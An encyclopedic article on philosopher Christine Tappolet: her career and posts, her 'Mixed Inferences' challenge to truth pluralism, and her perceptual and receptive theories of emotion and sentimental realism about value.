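# Christine Tappolet: philosopher of emotions and values, and member of the Montréal Declaration team

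## Who is Christine Tappolet, and what has the career been?

Christine Tappolet is a Swiss philosopher and a full professor of philosophy at the Université de Montréal. Most of her work is about emotions and values, especially whether people can learn what is dangerous from their fear, or what is admirable from their admiration. She has also written on weakness of will, well-being and the nature of truth. She was a member of the team behind the 2018 Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for artificial intelligence.

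Her main field besides the emotions is metaethics, the study of what moral and other value judgments mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. Much of metaethics concerns evaluative properties, features such as being admirable, dangerous or shameful that make a thing good or bad in some way. Tappolet defends sentimentalism, the view that evaluative properties or concepts are essentially tied to emotional responses. She also defends value realism, the view that things have evaluative properties objectively. She holds that the two views are compatible, although a property tied to our feelings may seem to depend on us.

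Tappolet (2012), in *Mais où va l'éthique fondamentale ?* ("But where is fundamental ethics going?"), described metaethics as a battlefield. Some philosophers think "one must not torture" can be true just as any ordinary judgment can, and that there may be objective moral facts that people can, with some luck, discover. Others think a moral judgment has no more truth value than a cheer. Constructivists, who think human beings build moral reality, fall somewhere in between. She added that metaethics cannot ignore psychology, neurology or evolutionary biology, because its own claims are descriptive. Normative ethics, which asks what people ought to do, can largely set these sciences aside by appealing to the distinction between facts and values.

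### Education and posts

Tappolet studied philosophy, German and English as an undergraduate at the University of Geneva. She then moved to London, where she took an MA at King's College in 1989 and an MPhil at the University of London in 1992. She returned to Geneva for her doctorate, which she completed under the philosopher Kevin Mulligan in 1996. Her publication list at Philosophie.ch includes a paper on the normativity of evaluative concepts, written for a 2011 collection in Mulligan's honour.

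Tappolet has worked at the Université de Montréal since 1997, when she started as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2008. *Christine Tappolet*, a profile from the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics written for a research stay in the fall of 2011, gives the same years for her MPhil, her doctorate and her move to Montréal.

From 2004 to 2013, Tappolet held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics and Metaethics. Canada Research Chairs are research professorships funded by the federal government. Universities nominate scholars for them, and the money goes towards salary and research, usually with a lighter teaching load. Terms last five or seven years, depending on the chair's rank, so her nine years imply at least one renewal.

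### Research centres, societies and honours

In 2009 Tappolet founded the Groupe de recherche interuniversitaire sur la normativité (GRIN), which she led until 2021. The group studies normativity, meaning whatever involves norms, reasons or what ought to be the case, as it relates to society, the emotions and knowledge. Its members come mainly from Montréal's four large universities: the Université de Montréal, the Université du Québec à Montréal, McGill and Concordia. For 2021–2022 GRIN had twenty researchers and offered about fifteen grants of up to $3,000 each to master's and doctoral students. It also hosts visiting speakers, including Sara Protasi, who spoke on envy and racial prejudice.

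In 2012 Tappolet became director of the Centre de recherche en éthique de l'Université de Montréal (CRÉUM). Over the next two years she oversaw its conversion from a single-university centre into the interuniversity Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ), with funding from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder. She was the CRÉ's founding director and held the post until 2021. The new name was in use by April 2015, when the Toronto centre announced a joint meeting in *Rencontre annuelle Montréal / Toronto* (2015).

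The CRÉ's mission is research and graduate training in all fields of ethics, "from meta-ethics to applied questions", according to a recent call for visiting scholars (Giroux 2025, *Fellowship for visiting researchers*). Its research has five branches. One combines metaethics and moral psychology, two cover politics and the economy, one covers health, and one covers animals and the environment. Some themes, including feminist ethics and the ethics of artificial intelligence, cut across these branches. Visitors get an office and present work in progress at a regular seminar. The centre works in French and English.

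Tappolet was also president of the Société de philosophie analytique, a French-language society for analytic philosophy, from 2012 to 2015. For part of 2012 and 2013, she was running a research group, an ethics centre and a learned society while holding the research chair. She visited the Hebrew University of Jerusalem as a distinguished professor in 2019 and was president of the Canadian Philosophical Association from 2020 to 2022. According to the Royal Society of Canada's *Christine Tappolet*, she was elected to its Academy of the Arts and Humanities in 2025.

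The main books, including those she edited with others, are these:

- *Émotions et valeurs* (2000)
- *Weakness of Will and Practical Irrationality* (2003), edited with Sarah Stroud
- *The Modularity of Emotions* (2007), edited with Luc Faucher
- *Les concepts de l'éthique* (2008 or 2009), with Ruwen Ogien
- *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016)
- *Shadows of the Soul* (2018), edited with Julien Deonna, Fabrice Teroni and Anita Konzelmann Ziv
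- *Philosophy of Emotion: A Contemporary Introduction* (2022)

The book site 49th Shelf's *Tappolet Christine* dates Tappolet's volume with Ogien to 2008, while the Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto, dates it to 2009.

### Mixed inferences

Before any of these books, Tappolet published a two-page paper, "Mixed Inferences", in the journal *Analysis* in 1997. It challenges truth pluralism, the view that sentences about different subjects can be true in different ways. Philosophers of logic are still arguing about the paper.

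The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* explains the motive for pluralism. It is natural to say that a sentence about the material world is true when it corresponds to the facts. If the same goes for sentences about morality or comedy, there must be moral and comic facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, which makes many philosophers uneasy. Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) revived the idea that truth might be less demanding in such areas. One candidate is superassertibility. Roughly, a claim is superassertible if there is good warrant for it and that warrant would survive any amount of further inquiry. "Torture is wrong" could then be true without any objective moral fact to make it so. Pluralism would therefore be an attractive middle position in metaethics, and this is the use Tappolet had in mind.

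Her objection starts from the fact that people reason across subjects all the time. The encyclopedia's example is about a cat:

1. This cat is wet.
2. This cat is funny.
3. So this cat is wet and funny.

Everyone would accept this argument. An argument is usually defined as valid when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. But suppose the first premise is true in the way that suits material things, and the second in the way that suits comedy. Then neither kind of truth can pass from the premises to the conclusion, because each belongs to only one premise. The argument starts to look like an equivocation, as if someone had used "bank" for a riverside in one line and for a lender in the next.

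*Validity for Strong Pluralists* (Cotnoir 2013) presents Tappolet's challenge as a choice among three options. A pluralist can deny that mixed arguments are ever valid, which is hard to believe. They can stop defining validity as the preservation of truth, which Tappolet regarded as a last resort, to be considered only after dropping pluralism. Or they can admit a general kind of truth that all the sentences share, but then, Tappolet asked, "why isn't it the only one we need?"

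In 1994, Timothy Williamson saw the difficulty before Tappolet did. Strollo (2026), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, credits them both.

### The exchange with Beall

The logician JC Beall (2000) offered a solution in *On Mixed Inferences and Pluralism about Truth Predicates*. He borrowed it from many-valued logic, which uses more values than true and false. Logicians in this field choose some of the values as "designated", meaning that a valid argument has to preserve them.

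Strollo (2021), in *Truth Pluralism and Many-Valued Logic*, gives a simple model of how this works for truth pluralism. The model has two ways of being true, t₁ and t₂, and one way of being false, f. The designated values are t₁ and t₂. An argument is valid if, necessarily, the conclusion has a designated value whenever all the premises do. In the cat argument, the first premise has t₁ and the second has t₂. Both values are designated, so the argument is valid provided that the conclusion must also have a designated value, whether t₁ or t₂. The pluralist seems to keep both the argument and the separate kinds of truth.

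Tappolet's reply, *Truth Pluralism and Many-valued Logics* (2000), followed Beall's note in the same issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly*. She first argued that all sentences with a value in D share a feature, designation, which is hard to see as anything but a kind of truth. In the model, to be designated is to have the value t₁ or t₂, and so to be true in one way or another, which makes designation general truth under a technical name.

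She then turned from arguments to single sentences, such as "This cat is wet and funny," which joins a material claim to a comic one. She asked in which way the whole sentence is true. Everyone accepts that a conjunction is true exactly when both of its parts are true, but this principle seems to use "true" in one sense throughout. Cotnoir's *Generic truth and mixed conjunctions* presents the choice as either denying that such conjunctions are true or accepting a general truth property that makes the other truth properties redundant.

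The third and most fundamental point is that Tappolet could find no rule of natural deduction, the standard system of step-by-step proof, that works differently for different kinds of truth. For example, the rule that allows anyone who has established A to conclude "A or B" works the same way whether A is about rain, arithmetic or cruelty. If the kind of truth makes no difference to which conclusions follow, it is hard to see why anyone needs more than one truth predicate.

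The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* notes that this is a serious problem only for "strong" pluralists, who reject any general truth property. Many pluralists accept such a property alongside the special ones. Nikolaj Pedersen, for instance, has argued that even if the general property exists, it exists only because the special ones do, so they remain more fundamental. That is a reasonable answer to the first point but a weaker one to the third, since the special properties still need a role.

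Cotnoir suggests how two kinds of truth might, after all, differ in what follows from them. Suppose that moral truths are always knowable in principle, while some truths about history are lost for good. Then "this is true, so someone could know it" is a safe inference in morality but not in history. The example is good, but it does not settle the matter, because the difference might lie in the subjects rather than in truth. W. V. Quine and Mark Sainsbury pressed a similar objection to pluralism, that the difference between "this tree is an oak" and "burning live cats is cruel" may come down to the difference between trees and cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that pluralists have yet to answer this objection adequately.

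Strong pluralists have tried to do without any shared property. In Cotnoir's system, each sentence gets a row of ones and zeros, with one place for each subject. "This cat is wet" might be ⟨1, 0⟩ and "this cat is funny" ⟨0, 1⟩. An argument is valid when, in every place and on every permitted assignment of values, the value of the premises taken together is no higher than that of the conclusion. This yields exactly the valid arguments of classical propositional logic, and no single property has to pass from premises to conclusion. But the system multiplies the values of conjuncts place by place, so "this cat is wet and funny" gets ⟨0, 0⟩, the same value as a sentence that is true of no subject at all. Tappolet's problem about conjunctions therefore remains, and Cotnoir accepts that a full defence has to deal with it separately.

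Strollo instead returns to Beall's idea and points out that many-valued logicians had already faced the same objection. The Polish logician Roman Suszko showed that, under some minimal conditions, any many-valued logic can be reduced to two values. If 1 replaces every designated value and 0 replaces all the others, the same arguments are valid. Suszko concluded that the extra values were a kind of illusion. Strollo replies that this conclusion does not follow from the mathematics, and that a strong pluralist can use designation to define validity without treating designation as a real property of truth.

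Even if Tappolet is right that one truth predicate is enough, value realism does not follow. Deflationists think that to call a sentence true is little more than to endorse it. They also have a single truth predicate, and they can apply it to moral sentences without believing in moral facts. A realist needs a further argument about evaluative properties and how anyone comes to know them, and Tappolet bases hers on the emotions.

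## What does Tappolet say emotions are?

For most of her career, Tappolet has held that emotions are perceptions of value. She set out this view in *Émotions et valeurs* (2000), where she drew on the earlier philosophers Max Scheler and Alexius von Meinong to argue that our knowledge of values depends on our emotions. Many philosophers instead agree with John Rawls that a moral belief is justified if it belongs to a coherent set of beliefs. Tappolet developed her theory in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016) and has since revised it.

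### Fear of a dog

In *Emotion and Perception*, the first chapter of the later book, Tappolet (2016) describes a walk along a lonely mountain lane. A huge dog leaps towards you. You see and hear it, and in some inarticulate way you take it to be a threat. Your heart pounds, your eyes widen and you feel a pang. Your attention fixes on the dog, you think it is about to tear you to pieces, and you want to run. Theories of emotion differ on which of these things is the fear and which only tend to come with it.

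The psychologist William James thought that fear was the feeling of bodily changes. Tappolet accepts that emotions involve feelings, but she raises two objections to his view that she considers decisive. First, fear is about something, such as a dog, while a bodily feeling like a headache is not. Second, fear can be mistaken, as when the dog turns out to be a toothless puppy, and a headache cannot be mistaken in that way. Someone might reply that a headache represents a state of the head. But fear would then represent a state of the body, and we judge whether someone is right to be afraid by looking at the dog, not her pulse.

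Other philosophers identify fear with a desire or an urge to act. A desire to escape is at least about something, but a desire is not mistaken when it fails to match the world, because the world has to change to match the desire. It does not help to say that desiring a thing represents it as desirable, because all emotions would then have the same content, and we hardly represent an attacking dog as desirable.

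Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum held that emotions are value judgments, so that to fear a dog is to judge that it is fearsome. This explains how fear can be about the dog and how it can be wrong. Tappolet objects that it brings emotion and judgment too close together. A sparrow can be afraid of a cat, and a small child of a dog, although neither has the concepts that such a judgment requires. Adults are also often afraid of things they judge to be harmless. Some philosophers therefore suggested that fear involves only the thought that the dog is fearsome, without any commitment to its truth. But entertaining a false thought is not a mistake, and merely thinking of something in a certain way does not explain why we act, since, as Tappolet remarks, someone who sees a cloud as a horse is unlikely to try to ride it.

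Tappolet herself proposes that fear of a dog is a perceptual experience of the dog as fearsome. By "fearsome" she means that the dog makes fear appropriate, which for a dog roughly means that it is dangerous. The fear presents its object, the dog, as having an evaluative property, danger, and is correct if and only if the dog has that property. She prefers "perceptual experience" to "perception" because emotions can be mistaken. You can experience a grey cat as black, but you cannot perceive that it is black unless it is. In the same way, you can experience a harmless dog as dangerous.

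### Representing danger without the concept of danger

The perceptual theory and the judgment theory agree that fear represents the dog as fearsome, but disagree about how. For Tappolet, the experience of fear has non-conceptual content, meaning that someone can have it without the concepts we would use to describe it. She contrasts looking at a jagged blue mountain range with judging that it is jagged and blue. The experience is like a picture and the judgment is like a description. Only the judgment requires the concepts "jagged" and "blue".

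Tappolet uses "concept" to mean a part of a thought that matters for reasoning. From "this cat is black" and "this crow is black", we can infer that at least two animals are black. The inference works because the concept black occurs in all three thoughts. A child's fear of a dog can present the dog as dangerous even if the child cannot make any such inferences about danger.

Some fears do require concepts. Nobody can fear a financial meltdown without some idea of what one is. But Tappolet claims only that the evaluative part of the content does not require concepts, so someone can fear a meltdown without having the concept of the fearsome.

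### The argument from similarity

The main argument for the theory is that emotions and sensory experiences have a lot in common. There is something it is like to be afraid of a dog, just as there is something it is like to see a blue poppy. Neither is directly under our control. You can breathe slowly to ward off panic, but you cannot decide to be afraid, any more than you can decide to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause both, and both can represent the world correctly or incorrectly.

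Reasoning also has little direct effect on either. In Tappolet's example, you are afraid of an angry tiger behind iron bars even though you know it cannot reach you. The exception is fear that rests on a belief. If you are afraid because you think a friend was hurt in an accident, the fear goes away when you learn that he is safe. But even here, according to Tappolet, the belief causes the fear and is not a premise from which you infer it.

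The last similarity concerns degrees. We can see many more shades of blue than we have words for, and our experience changes continuously as the colour does. Fear also comes in degrees, which seem to correspond to degrees of danger. Tappolet borrows an example from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which intense fear is an appropriate response to a furious bull but not to a mildly irritated cow.

Paul Dumouchel challenged this last point in *Émotion et perception* (2002), a critical study of the first book. He argued that the strength of an emotion often has little to do with the value it responds to. An insult to me makes me angrier than the same insult to a stranger, though it is no more insulting. Most of our emotions would then be incorrect, but we would never accept that most of our visual experiences are. Tappolet (2002) replied in *Les émotions et leurs conditions d'adéquation* ("Emotions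 and their conditions of correctness") that vision has the same problem. Distant mountains look bluish, for example, and we have learned to correct for it.

The comparison with the mountains is helpful up to a point. We can walk up to a mountain and see that it is not blue, but it is less obvious how to check an insult. Tappolet later suggests, in *Précis de Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2018), noticing where our reactions differ from other people's, or from our own at other times, and working out what may have interfered with them. This is reasonable, but if nearly everyone is biased towards themselves, comparing reactions may take a long time to reveal the bias.

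### Fear of what we know to be harmless

Philosophers call an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists against the person's own judgment. An example is fear of a small, friendly dog that you know is harmless. If fear were a judgment, you would be judging both that the dog is dangerous and that it is not. Tappolet thinks any fault in your fear is less serious than such a contradiction.

She compares the case to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. She believes that they are equal, and her experience conflicts with that belief and persists, but she does not hold contradictory beliefs. Fear of the friendly dog has the same structure. Sometimes the emotion is right and the belief is wrong. If you feel afraid on a street at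 night while telling yourself that there is nothing to worry about, you may really be in danger.

Bennett Helm objected that it is not irrational to see a stick as bent when it is half under water, but it does seem irrational to be terrified of a dog you know to be harmless. Michael Brady agreed, and added that you are under some rational pressure to give up either the fear or the judgment. But it would make no sense to ask someone to stop seeing the lines as unequal.

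Brady's explanation was that fear captures and holds our attention. You have decided that the dog is harmless, yet you keep checking whether it is, which is a waste of effort by your own judgment. Tappolet replies that this explanation does not work for emotions in general. When we are bored, our attention wanders. Slight disgust at a bug in a salad may briefly turn our attention away, which is not especially wasteful, even if we judge that the bug is not disgusting. Besides, even if the bent stick also caught our attention, we would not call it irrational to see it as bent.

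Her own explanation is that emotional dispositions are plastic. You may be unable to stop being afraid now, but over months or years you can change what frightens you through therapy or by living in a different environment. Even scientists who believe that the basic emotions are innate accept that learning shapes them. Young rhesus monkeys, for example, become afraid of snakes only after seeing other monkeys react with fear. On this account, calling a fear irrational means that something may be wrong with the disposition behind it and that the person should try to improve it. People cannot retrain their eyesight in this way, so we do not demand that they improve it.

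This explains why it makes sense to criticise the fear, but it explains less convincingly why the fear is irrational. Tappolet mentions Richard Gregory's suggestion that the Müller-Lyer illusion occurs only in cultures where people see many sharp corners. If so, vision is also somewhat plastic. Yet a person who could train herself out of the illusion, but had not bothered to, would hardly be irrational for seeing the lines as unequal. The possibility of change may be necessary for irrationality but not enough.

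### Differences from the senses

Critics have pointed out other differences between emotions and perceptions. To be afraid of the dog, you have to see it, hear it, remember it or at least imagine it. Emotions always need another mental state like these, which Tappolet calls a "cognitive basis". We also have no sense organ for danger. In *Are Emotions Perceptual Experiences of Value?*, Whiting (2012) concluded that we should reject the perceptual theory because emotions have no perceptual modality of their own, comparable to sight or hearing. Emotions are also positive or negative, and usually pleasant or unpleasant, while simply seeing a colour is none of these.

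Tappolet accepts that these differences are real, but replies that they show only that emotions are not sensory experiences. She adds that there may be other kinds of perception. For example, we perceive the position of our limbs without anything we would normally call a sense organ. On a broader definition, perception is a kind of awareness of things and their qualities, which does not rule out emotions. She does not much mind if readers prefer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions".

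Broadening the notion of perception makes the theory easier to defend but less informative. Much of the theory's initial appeal came from the idea that fear works like sight, which we understand fairly well. The less perception has to resemble sight, the less we learn from being told that fear is a kind of perception.

Brady also argued that emotions do not justify value judgments in the way that the senses justify ordinary beliefs. If someone asks why you think there is a dog in the lane, "I can see it" is a good answer. But "I am afraid of it" is a poor answer to why you think the dog is dangerous, and you will have to mention its sharp teeth and short temper.

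Tappolet answers that this has more to do with values than with emotions. A dog is dangerous because of its other features, so it is natural to ask which ones. Fear can also be unjustified because of a fault in its cognitive basis. If a trustworthy friend has told you that a fierce-looking dog is toothless, but you still believe without justification that it has sharp teeth, your fear is unjustified too. Fear can still give you some initial reason to believe that a dog is dangerous, though other evidence can outweigh it.

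The second book makes a weaker claim about justification than the first. Tappolet summarised the earlier theory in 2002, writing that a belief about value is justified if and only if it rests on an emotion that we have no reason to think unreliable. This would make emotion the only source of justified beliefs about value. The 2016 chapter requires only that emotions provide some initial justification, and leaves room for other sources. Many of the similarities between emotion and perception were already in the first book. The second mainly adds the liberal account of perception, replies to a decade of criticism, and chapters on action and responsibility.

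### Lemaire and the question of how danger appears

The second book had a mixed reception. In *Christine Tappolet, Emotions, Values, and Agency*, De Mesel recommended it mainly for showing how the theory of emotion fits with plausible theories of value. In *Emotions, Value, and Agency*, Zaborowski was less impressed, noting that only one of the five chapters was entirely new and finding that the chapters did not always match. In *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) called the theory sophisticated but had doubts about it.

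The French philosopher Stéphane Lemaire made some of the most detailed criticisms. In 2013 he and Jérôme Dokic had argued that fear does not itself show us that a dog is dangerous. On their view, our existing beliefs, habits and memories about dogs supply that information, and fear is like a red flag attached to it. They reasoned that colours can appear in experience because they are dispositions to affect us in certain ways, and that values are not dispositions of this kind. Tappolet replied that shapes are not dispositions to affect us either, yet we see them.

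Lemaire (2018) returned to the problem in *Sur la phénoménologie évaluative et le caractère approprié des émotions* ("On evaluative phenomenology and the appropriateness of emotions"). When I see a red ball, my experience presents something round and red. It is less clear what in my fear presents the danger, because most of what I feel is my own body, with its racing heart and tense muscles. These feelings seem to be about my body, and it is hard to see how they could attach a property to a dog several metres away. The problem is worse when fear rests on a belief. If I am afraid that the local nuclear power station will pollute my drinking water, I represent the object of my fear with concepts. The theory then requires a state that combines a conceptual representation of the object with a non-conceptual representation of the danger, and Lemaire knows of no other state like that.

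This difficulty seems more serious than the missing sense organ. The comparison with shape shows that values could appear in experience, but it doesn't explain how they do.

Lemaire also doubts that correctness matters. He imagines a small community in the Amazon that faces constant danger. If fear is correct whenever there is danger, these people should be afraid all the time, and they could do nothing else. It is better for them to be less afraid, and Lemaire sees no reason to care that their calm is "incorrect". Tappolet allowed in 2002 that we can judge an emotion as prudent or moral as well as correct, so she can say that constant fear would be correct but unwise. And correctness does matter if people learn about danger from their fear, because the calm that made the villagers' lives bearable would also make them worse at noticing which paths to avoid. Tappolet replied to Lemaire and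 her other critics in *Réponses à mes critiques* (2018), published in the same issue of the journal *Philosophiques*.

### The attitudinal theory

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni avoid Lemaire's question by denying that danger is part of what fear represents. Believing that it will rain and hoping that it will rain, for example, are different attitudes to the same content. As they explain in *Emotions as Attitudes*, the judgment theory and the perceptual theory each give all emotions a single attitude, either judging or perceiving. Both theories must therefore distinguish fear from anger by their content, such as danger for fear and offence for anger.

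Deonna and Teroni think the difference lies in the attitude. When you are afraid of the dog, your fear represents only the dog. Fear is related to danger because it is an attitude that is correct only towards dangerous things, just as belief is correct only towards what is true. You can believe that it is raining without also representing your belief as true. The attitude is a readiness to act in a certain way towards the dog, which you feel in your body.

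Mauro Rossi and Tappolet criticise this theory in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?* (2019). They argue that Deonna and Teroni's main argument does not show that evaluative properties are absent from the content of emotions, and that the attitudinal theory faces a dilemma of its own. They present these criticisms as indirect support for the perceptual theory. The comparison with belief does leave the matter open, since fear might be a distinctive attitude and also represent danger.

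In a note to the 2016 chapter, Tappolet had already suggested that the attitudinal theory is a version of the view that emotions are urges to act. If she is right, her objection to that view applies here too. A readiness to run from a dangerous dog is obviously useful, but it is harder to say what makes it correct. Deonna and Teroni, however, do not have to explain how danger appears in experience, as Tappolet does, so neither side has a clear advantage. The dispute is about the central claim of the perceptual theory, that emotions have evaluative content much as visual experiences have empirical content. Milona (2021) explains that all perceptual theorists hold this view.

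### The receptive theory

In the early 2020s Tappolet changed her model. She still thinks emotions represent values without concepts, but she now compares them with representations of magnitudes, such as distance, instead of with colour vision. She calls this the receptive theory.

A magnitude is anything that comes in amounts. A representation of a magnitude is analog if the representation itself varies with the amount. In a mercury thermometer, for example, a higher column stands for a higher temperature. A digital display isn't analog in this sense, because "30" is no larger on the screen than "20". We seem to represent distance in a way similar to the thermometer. A cat jumping onto a wall pushes off harder when the wall is higher, even though it has no concept of metres.

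Fear could track danger in the same way. If the dog is asleep behind a fence, then awake, then loose in the lane, then running at you, the danger grows at each stage, and so does your fear if it is working well. You don't need a concept of danger for this, or a unit to measure it in. Your fear is correct when its strength matches the danger, and exaggerated when it is too strong. Tappolet had already listed this match among the similarities between emotions and perception in 2000, and her account now relies mostly on it.

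The new comparison deals well with the objections about sense organs and cognitive bases. We have no sense organ for distance. We estimate it from what we see and hear, and sometimes from memory, so the estimate depends on other mental states, as fear does. If we can still represent distance without concepts, then the fact that fear depends on seeing the dog is no reason to deny that fear represents danger. Tappolet also no longer has to use the word "perception" in an unusually broad sense.

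Another objection is that the comparison does not explain why fear feels bad, since an estimate of distance is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It also does not explain why fear represents danger in particular. Mercury in a thermometer represents temperature because it reliably rises and falls with it. Jesse Prinz gave a similar account of emotions, but Tappolet rejected it in 2016 because she held that emotions go wrong "more often than not". She therefore needs another explanation, and Dumouchel's old point makes it harder to find one. We fear a threat more when it is to ourselves than when it is to a stranger, so the explanation has to show why fear represents the danger itself and not the danger to the person who feels it.

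Some recent work rejects the whole approach. Olivier Massin defends a "reactive theory", on which emotions are reactions to values, as an alternative to the judgment, perceptual and attitudinal theories. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, denies that emotions are representations at all. He thinks they are ways of engaging with things, through which we express what we care about. Fear of the dog would then express how much you care about your safety, and it would not fit the dog by representing it accurately. To answer Pál-Wallin, Tappolet would have to show that fear represents danger, not just give a better model of how it does. For that she still relies on the thought that a person who is afraid of a harmless dog has got something wrong about the dog.

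## How do emotions bear on values, action and well-being?

If fear can be right or wrong about a dog, then fear may also help to explain what it is for a dog to be fearsome. Tappolet's theory of value starts from a formula that many sentimentalists accept:

x is admirable if and only if admiration is fitting toward x.

Similar formulas connect the disgusting with disgust, the shameful with shame and the fearsome with fear. Sentimentalists regard them as conceptual truths, which hold because of the concepts involved and not because of anything we discover about the world. The formula is attractive because value judgments can be true or false and also guide action, and these two features are hard to combine. A sentimentalist can explain how value judgments guide action by pointing out that emotions such as fear and shame tend to move us to act. But the account depends heavily on what "fitting"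 means.

### Two meanings of "fitting"

Most sentimentalists treat "fitting" as a normative word. For them, a lie is shameful if and only if you ought to be ashamed of it. In *Valeurs et émotions, les perspectives du néo-sentimentalisme* ("Values and emotions: the prospects for neo-sentimentalism"), Tappolet (2012) argues that "fitting" means "correct". Admiration for a friend is fitting when it represents the friend as he is, so he has to be admirable. She compares this with calling a belief true. We may want true beliefs and fitting emotions, but that does not make "true" or "fitting" normative. Similarly, if you are looking for someone tall, Anna meets your requirement by being tall, but "tall" is still a descriptive word.

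In one of Tappolet's arguments, you meet a bear in the woods and ought to curl up on the ground. The natural explanation is that the bear is fearsome. On the normative reading, you ought to curl up because you ought to feel fear, fear involves a desire to escape, and curling up is the best way to escape. Nobody would explain herself in such a roundabout way afterwards. A follower of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon could say more directly that the imminent attack is a reason both to be afraid and to curl up, and that the bear's being fearsome adds nothing. Tappolet replies that the attack gives you a reason only because injury and death are bad, so the explanation still depends on values.

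Her other argument seems stronger. It may be wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, but the joke can still be funny. It may be unwise to envy a rich friend's possessions, even if they are enviable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson concluded that sentimentalists must separate moral and prudential reasons for an emotion from reasons that bear on whether the joke is funny or the possessions are enviable. This is hard if "fitting" means "what you ought to feel", because morality and prudence also affect what you ought to feel. If it means "correct", the cruelty of the joke is irrelevant to whether your amusement is fitting.

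### Is the formula circular?

This reading is obviously circular. Admiration is correct when its object is admirable, so the formula seems to reduce to the claim that something is admirable if and only if it is admirable. Tappolet agrees that nobody could use it to identify admirable people. Its purpose is to clarify the concept of the admirable by showing what it takes to have that concept. For example, we call things funny because they amuse us, and in the most basic cases we have nothing better to go on than our amusement. Pointing this out clarifies the concept of the funny without breaking it down into simpler concepts.

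Tappolet contrasts her formula with an empty one, on which x is a proton if and only if it is correct to judge that x is a proton. Making that judgment requires already having the concept of a proton, so the formula cannot explain how anyone acquires the concept. If amusement were a judgment that something is funny, the formula for the funny would be empty too. But on Tappolet's view, a small child can be amused by a face without having the concept of the funny. Her reply to the charge of circularity therefore depends on her claim that emotions have non-conceptual content, and a critic who rejects that claim can renew the charge.

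The philosopher Philip Pettit had a more informative proposal for colours. When people disagree about a colour, they look for something that may have interfered, such as poor light, and discount the reactions it affected. For Pettit, something is red if and only if it looks red under the conditions that survive this practice. Tappolet considers a similar formula for values but points out that nothing guarantees that the surviving conditions will show us things as they are. We can only hope that they do, and we need the word "correct" again to say what we are hoping for.

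### Objective values

In her 2018 summary of *Emotions, Values, and Agency*, Tappolet calls her position "sentimental realism". She holds that the concept of the admirable depends on our responses, because nobody can explain it without mentioning admiration, but that the property does not, so someone could be admirable even if there were no one to admire them. She also thinks people could all be wrong about what is funny even after discounting every distortion, which means that being funny is not just a matter of what amuses them at that point.

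A concept that depends on us can refer to a property that doesn't. Sourness is a rough comparison. Children learn what "sour" means by tasting things like lemons, but the acid in a lemon would be there even if nobody could taste it.

Lemaire nevertheless argued that if admiration presents an objective property, it cannot justify a judgment that uses a response-dependent concept, just as seeing an object's shape does not justify a claim about its beauty. Tappolet used Lemaire as an example in her reply. She admires him, and on that basis she believes that he is admirable. Her belief seems justified, at least initially, and it is about the same property as her admiration, although only the belief requires the concept.

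This is a good reply, but the comparison with lemons has a limit. Chemists can check whether our tongues are reliable because they can detect acid without tasting it, and we have no such test for the admirable. Tappolet thinks that natural properties constitute evaluative ones, but she describes these natural properties as disjunctive. One person might be admirable for her courage, another for her patience and a third for her piano playing. If these traits have nothing in common except that admiration suits them all, that is what a philosopher who thinks we project our feelings onto the world would expect. Sentimentalism is therefore compatible with realism, but it gives us little reason to be realists.

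### When an emotion justifies a belief

Tappolet holds that your amusement at a joke gives you initial justification for believing that it is funny. Even if you have no other evidence, this justification is enough unless you have a reason to think your amusement is misplaced, which philosophers call a "defeater". For example, your amusement is not a good guide if you have been smoking marijuana or if the joke is about your sister. If it would be wrong to laugh, that is not a defeater, because it does not make your amusement less accurate. Nobody can list all the defeaters in advance. We discover them by experience, as we discovered that colours are harder to see at night.

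In 2018 the philosopher Anne Meylan suggested that an emotion might be justified by the reliability of the process that produces it. Tappolet was tempted by the idea but wary of it, because she doubts that our emotions are very reliable. Natural selection may have prepared us for mammoths, poisonous mushrooms and rival chiefs, but we now live very differently. She thinks emotions are, at best, reliable in a narrow range of circumstances.

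These doubts are a problem for her own account. Anyone who shares them has a general reason to distrust their own emotions, and if that reason is a defeater, their emotions will justify very few of their beliefs. Tappolet could insist that a defeater must be more specific, such as evidence that you in particular are too afraid of dogs. But people may also disagree about specific evidence. Writing on a transatlantic flight, Tappolet thought that fear of flying is correct because a single fault could make the plane fall like a stone, though she knew that driving is statistically more dangerous. Her view is consistent, since flying and driving may both be dangerous, but it is hard to see what evidence could correct a fear of flying if accident statistics cannot.

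### Fear without a desire to escape

Fear of a dog usually comes with a desire to avoid being bitten. Tappolet denies that the desire is part of the fear, or that fear triggers a fixed response such as running away. Even frightened animals behave more flexibly than philosophers have tended to think, and people normally decide what to do.

Her main example comes from Kendall Walton. Charles is watching a horror film in which green slime seems to be coming towards him. He screams and grips his chair, but he has no desire to get away, because he knows that the slime is fictional. Tappolet calls his fear "contemplative". Walton concluded instead that Charles is not literally afraid, and the example alone does not show which of them is right. Emotions about the past may be more convincing. You can feel compassion for what a friend went through years ago, even if she has recovered and there is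 nothing left to do for her. You can also feel a moment of fear when you remember a car that nearly hit you. Joy, awe and admiration for a landscape often involve no desire even in ordinary cases.

Tappolet also argues, against Nussbaum, that fear need not concern one's own well-being, because we can be afraid for strangers. If you see an unknown child wander towards the edge of a railway platform, you will probably want to do something, even though the child is the one in danger. Nussbaum could reply that you have come to care about the child's safety. But if "your own well-being" covers everything you care about, the claim that fear concerns it is much less interesting.

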